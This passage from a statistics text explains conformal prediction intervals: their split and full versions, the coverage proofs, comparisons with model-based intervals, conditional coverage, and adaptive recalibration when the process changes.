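Suppose each observation consists of some known features x and an outcome y. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe split conformal prediction, which builds an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α in four steps:

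1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m observations.
2. Fit any forecasting method to the training set. Call its forecast f(x).
3. Calculate the absolute errors |y − f(x)| on the calibration set, and let d be the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new observation with features x, report the interval f(x) ± d.

With 19 calibration errors and α = 10%, k is 18, so d is the second-largest error. If k exceeds m, no error is large enough and the interval must be infinitely long. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration errors, and a 95% interval at least 19.

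The proof uses the same argument as for the range of the sample. The calibration set played no part in the fit, so the m calibration errors and the error on the new observation are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than d, which means that its rank is at most k. The coverage is therefore

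k/(m + 1),

which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k, and less than 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof does not require the forecasts to be accurate. A useless method gives large errors and long intervals, but the coverage is still right. The split is necessary because fitting the model to all the data would make the calibration errors smaller than the error on the new observation, as in the example with ten coefficients.

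With a split, only part of the data goes into the fit. In full conformal prediction, the forecaster treats each possible outcome y in turn as if it were the new observation, refits the method to all the data including that value, and keeps y in the interval if its error is not among the largest. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that this avoids the loss of accuracy from splitting but takes much more computation.

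Neither version guarantees that misses fall equally often above and below the interval. If the forecast for the exponential waiting times is their mean, split conformal prediction gives approximately 1 ± 2.00, and all its misses are again above the interval. The forecaster can correct this by using signed errors to calibrate the two ends separately, with a miss rate of α/2 at each end.

### The cost of ignoring a correct model

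Burnaev and Vovk (2018), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, calculated how much conformal prediction loses when a Bayesian model is exactly right. The model is a linear regression with normal errors of known standard deviation σ and a normal prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. They compared the model's prediction interval with a full conformal interval that is based on the same regression and calibrated separately at each end.

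They proved that the difference between the upper ends of the two intervals, multiplied by √n, is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

q(1 − q)/f(z)² − σ²c,

where q is 1 − α/2, z is the q-quantile of the regression errors, f is their density, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features and equals 1 if the regression has an intercept. The lower ends have the same variance. The fraction q(1 − q)/f(z)² is the large-sample variance of a sample quantile multiplied by n, so it measures the cost of locating the tail from the few observations there.

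For a 95% interval with an intercept, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.5σ/√n. With 1,000 observations this is 0.08σ, for an interval 3.92σ long. Moving one end by that much changes the coverage by about half a percentage point. For a 99% interval the standard deviation is nearly twice as large, because fewer observations fall in the tails.

Lei and colleagues compared three methods, all using the same linear regression, in simulations with 100 observations, ten features and a nominal level of 90%. In setting A, the linear model with normal errors is correct. In setting B, the true relationship is curved and the errors have very heavy tails. In setting C, the relationship is linear, but the features are correlated and the heavy-tailed errors are more spread out for some observations than for others. The table gives coverage, with mean interval length in brackets.

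| Setting | Model interval | Full conformal | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model right | 90.0% (3.48) | 90.4% (3.53) | 90.5% (3.84) |
| B, model wrong | 93.3% (8.71) | 91.5% (6.59) | 89.8% (7.38) |
| C, model wrong | 94.3% (33.9) | 90.4% (20.6) | 89.6% (24.9) |

In setting A, the full conformal interval is only 1.5% longer than the model's, and the split interval is 10% longer. In the other settings, the model's interval is too long instead of too short, because a few very large errors inflate the estimated standard deviation but barely change a quantile of the errors. Ignoring the model therefore improves both coverage and length.

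A forecaster can also use the model to choose which outcomes to include, and calibrate that choice on the data. Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions*, keep an outcome unless its density under the fitted model is among the lowest. For exponential data and an exponential model, this gives an interval from 0 to about 3.00 instead of 1 ± 2.00. They prove that the coverage guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, and that the region approaches the shortest possible length if the model is right.

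A bad model can still make these regions very long. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) addresses this problem for a forecasting method that may be biased in its new setting. If the forecasts are unbiased, measuring each error by its distance from zero works best. If they are all too low, measuring each error by its distance from the average error r̄ works better, but a small calibration set gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

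Their simpler method measures the distance from a·r̄, where

a = 1 − s²/(n·r̄²),

s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is their number. If the formula gives a negative value, a is zero. When the average error is small relative to its standard error s/√n, the method therefore treats the forecasts as unbiased, and when it is large, it corrects for almost the whole bias. This is the same kind of shrinkage that the previous section applied to the gap between two estimates. A second version uses a heavy-tailed prior for the bias and moves more gradually from one measure to the other.

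In one test, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues trained a method to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50, then applied it to the same age group and to people over 50. The table gives the mean lengths of nominal 90% intervals calibrated on ten errors.

| Error measure | Aged 18 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from zero | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Distance from the average error | 3.63 | 2.92 |
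| Bayesian model with a fixed prior centred on zero | 3.45 | 5.02 |
| Shrinkage, simpler version | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| Shrinkage, heavy-tailed version | 3.44 | 2.86 |

Both shrinkage methods are close to the best in each group. With 50 calibration errors, they have little advantage left in the younger group, where every measure in the table gives almost the same length. The guarantee covers people over 50 only because the calibration errors come from that group too.

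In the previous section, a more accurate adaptive estimate needed a longer confidence interval to keep its coverage. Here the calibration step keeps the coverage the same whichever measure the forecaster chooses, so a poor choice affects only the interval's length.

### Why the trade-off is milder for outcomes

Past forecast errors are direct observations of the errors a prediction interval has to allow for. A forecaster can estimate how often a range of a certain width will contain the outcome by checking how often it did so before. After 400 independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed coverage of a 95% interval is about one percentage point.

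A confidence interval for a forecast probability cannot be checked this way. The forecaster can see whether rain followed each day, but not how probable it was. To judge whether an interval from 0.84 to 0.92 contains the true probability, the forecaster needs either many days with the same probability or a model that connects different days.

Estimation error also matters less, because most of a prediction interval's length comes from the randomness of the outcome. If counting triples the standard error, it triples the length of a confidence interval but adds little to a 95% prediction interval, which would be almost four standard deviations long anyway. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites a result by Lei and colleagues that, in some settings and with large samples, split conformal intervals are no wider than the best intervals a forecaster with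 full knowledge could report.

### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all situations. Conditional coverage, the coverage in one particular situation such as a winter week, can differ widely from it.

Suppose forecast errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 on half of all days (calm) and 3 on the other half (turbulent). If the forecaster calibrates on all days together, a 90% interval extends about 3.85 on either side of the forecast. It contains the outcome on almost every calm day but on only 80% of turbulent days. Separate intervals would extend 1.64 on calm days and 4.93 on turbulent ones, and would also be 15% shorter on average.

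If the forecaster knows in advance which kind of day is coming, calibrating separately for each kind restores the guarantee within both groups. Eck and Crawford call this local validity. Each group needs enough errors of its own, at least 19 for a 95% interval, so dividing the data finely causes the same shortage of data as counting what happened after rare values.

Without further assumptions, no method that produces intervals of finite length can guarantee conditional coverage at every value of a continuous measurement such as humidity. This limit is closely related to Barber's result for conditional probabilities.

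A model can help here without weakening the average guarantee. Lei and colleagues divide each error by an estimate of its typical size in that situation, use the ratios to calibrate a cutoff, and multiply the cutoff by the estimate for the new observation. In the example, a correct model of the spread would give the two separate intervals. A wrong model would produce too many misses on one kind of day, calm or turbulent, and too few on the other, but the overall miss rate would still be right.

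Lei and colleagues also prove that split conformal intervals approach the right conditional coverage in large samples if the forecasts converge to the true mean and the errors have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution in every situation. The forecaster would have to defend both assumptions about the process, just as they would defend those of any model.

### When the process changes

Past errors are a good guide only if future errors resemble them. If the standard deviation of normal errors doubles, a 90% interval calibrated on the old errors covers 59% of new outcomes. Recalibrating on recent errors restores coverage gradually. When half of the errors in the calibration window come from after the change, coverage is still about 81%.

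*Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* compares published one-week-ahead forecasts of cumulative deaths and counts how often the outcomes fell above and below the prediction intervals. Several forecasts did well in May and June, but from August to December most models had trouble producing reliable intervals. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* reports lower coverage for Sweden than for the other Nordic countries and links it to changes in trends, although the difference was not significant after adjustment for the number of cases.

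Duerst and Schöley defend the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones by quoting an argument that anyone who expects them to differ should explain why. The assumption is a reasonable starting point and suits their purpose well, which is to find out how unusual a number of deaths would be if normal conditions had continued. An outcome far outside the interval is then evidence that conditions changed. But a supplier planning for next month's demand needs an interval that still works after conditions change.

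Time series are rarely exchangeable even when the process is stable, so the exact guarantee of split conformal prediction does not apply to them. For a stationary series, the large-sample result of Lee and Scholtes takes its place. For a changing one, Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 to adjust the intervals after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the miss rate that the forecaster uses to calibrate the interval at time t. After each outcome, the forecaster sets

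αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the next interval longer, and each success makes the next one slightly shorter. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the forecaster reports an interval that contains every possible value, and if it reaches 1, an empty one.

Adding up the adjustments over T periods shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). The rule keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, so this difference approaches zero as T grows, however the process changes. With α = α₁ = 5% and γ = 0.05, the average miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is within two percentage points of the target.

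This guarantee, too, holds only on average, in this case over time. The rule adjusts only after a miss, so misses may cluster in the weeks just after a change, when they harm a supplier most.
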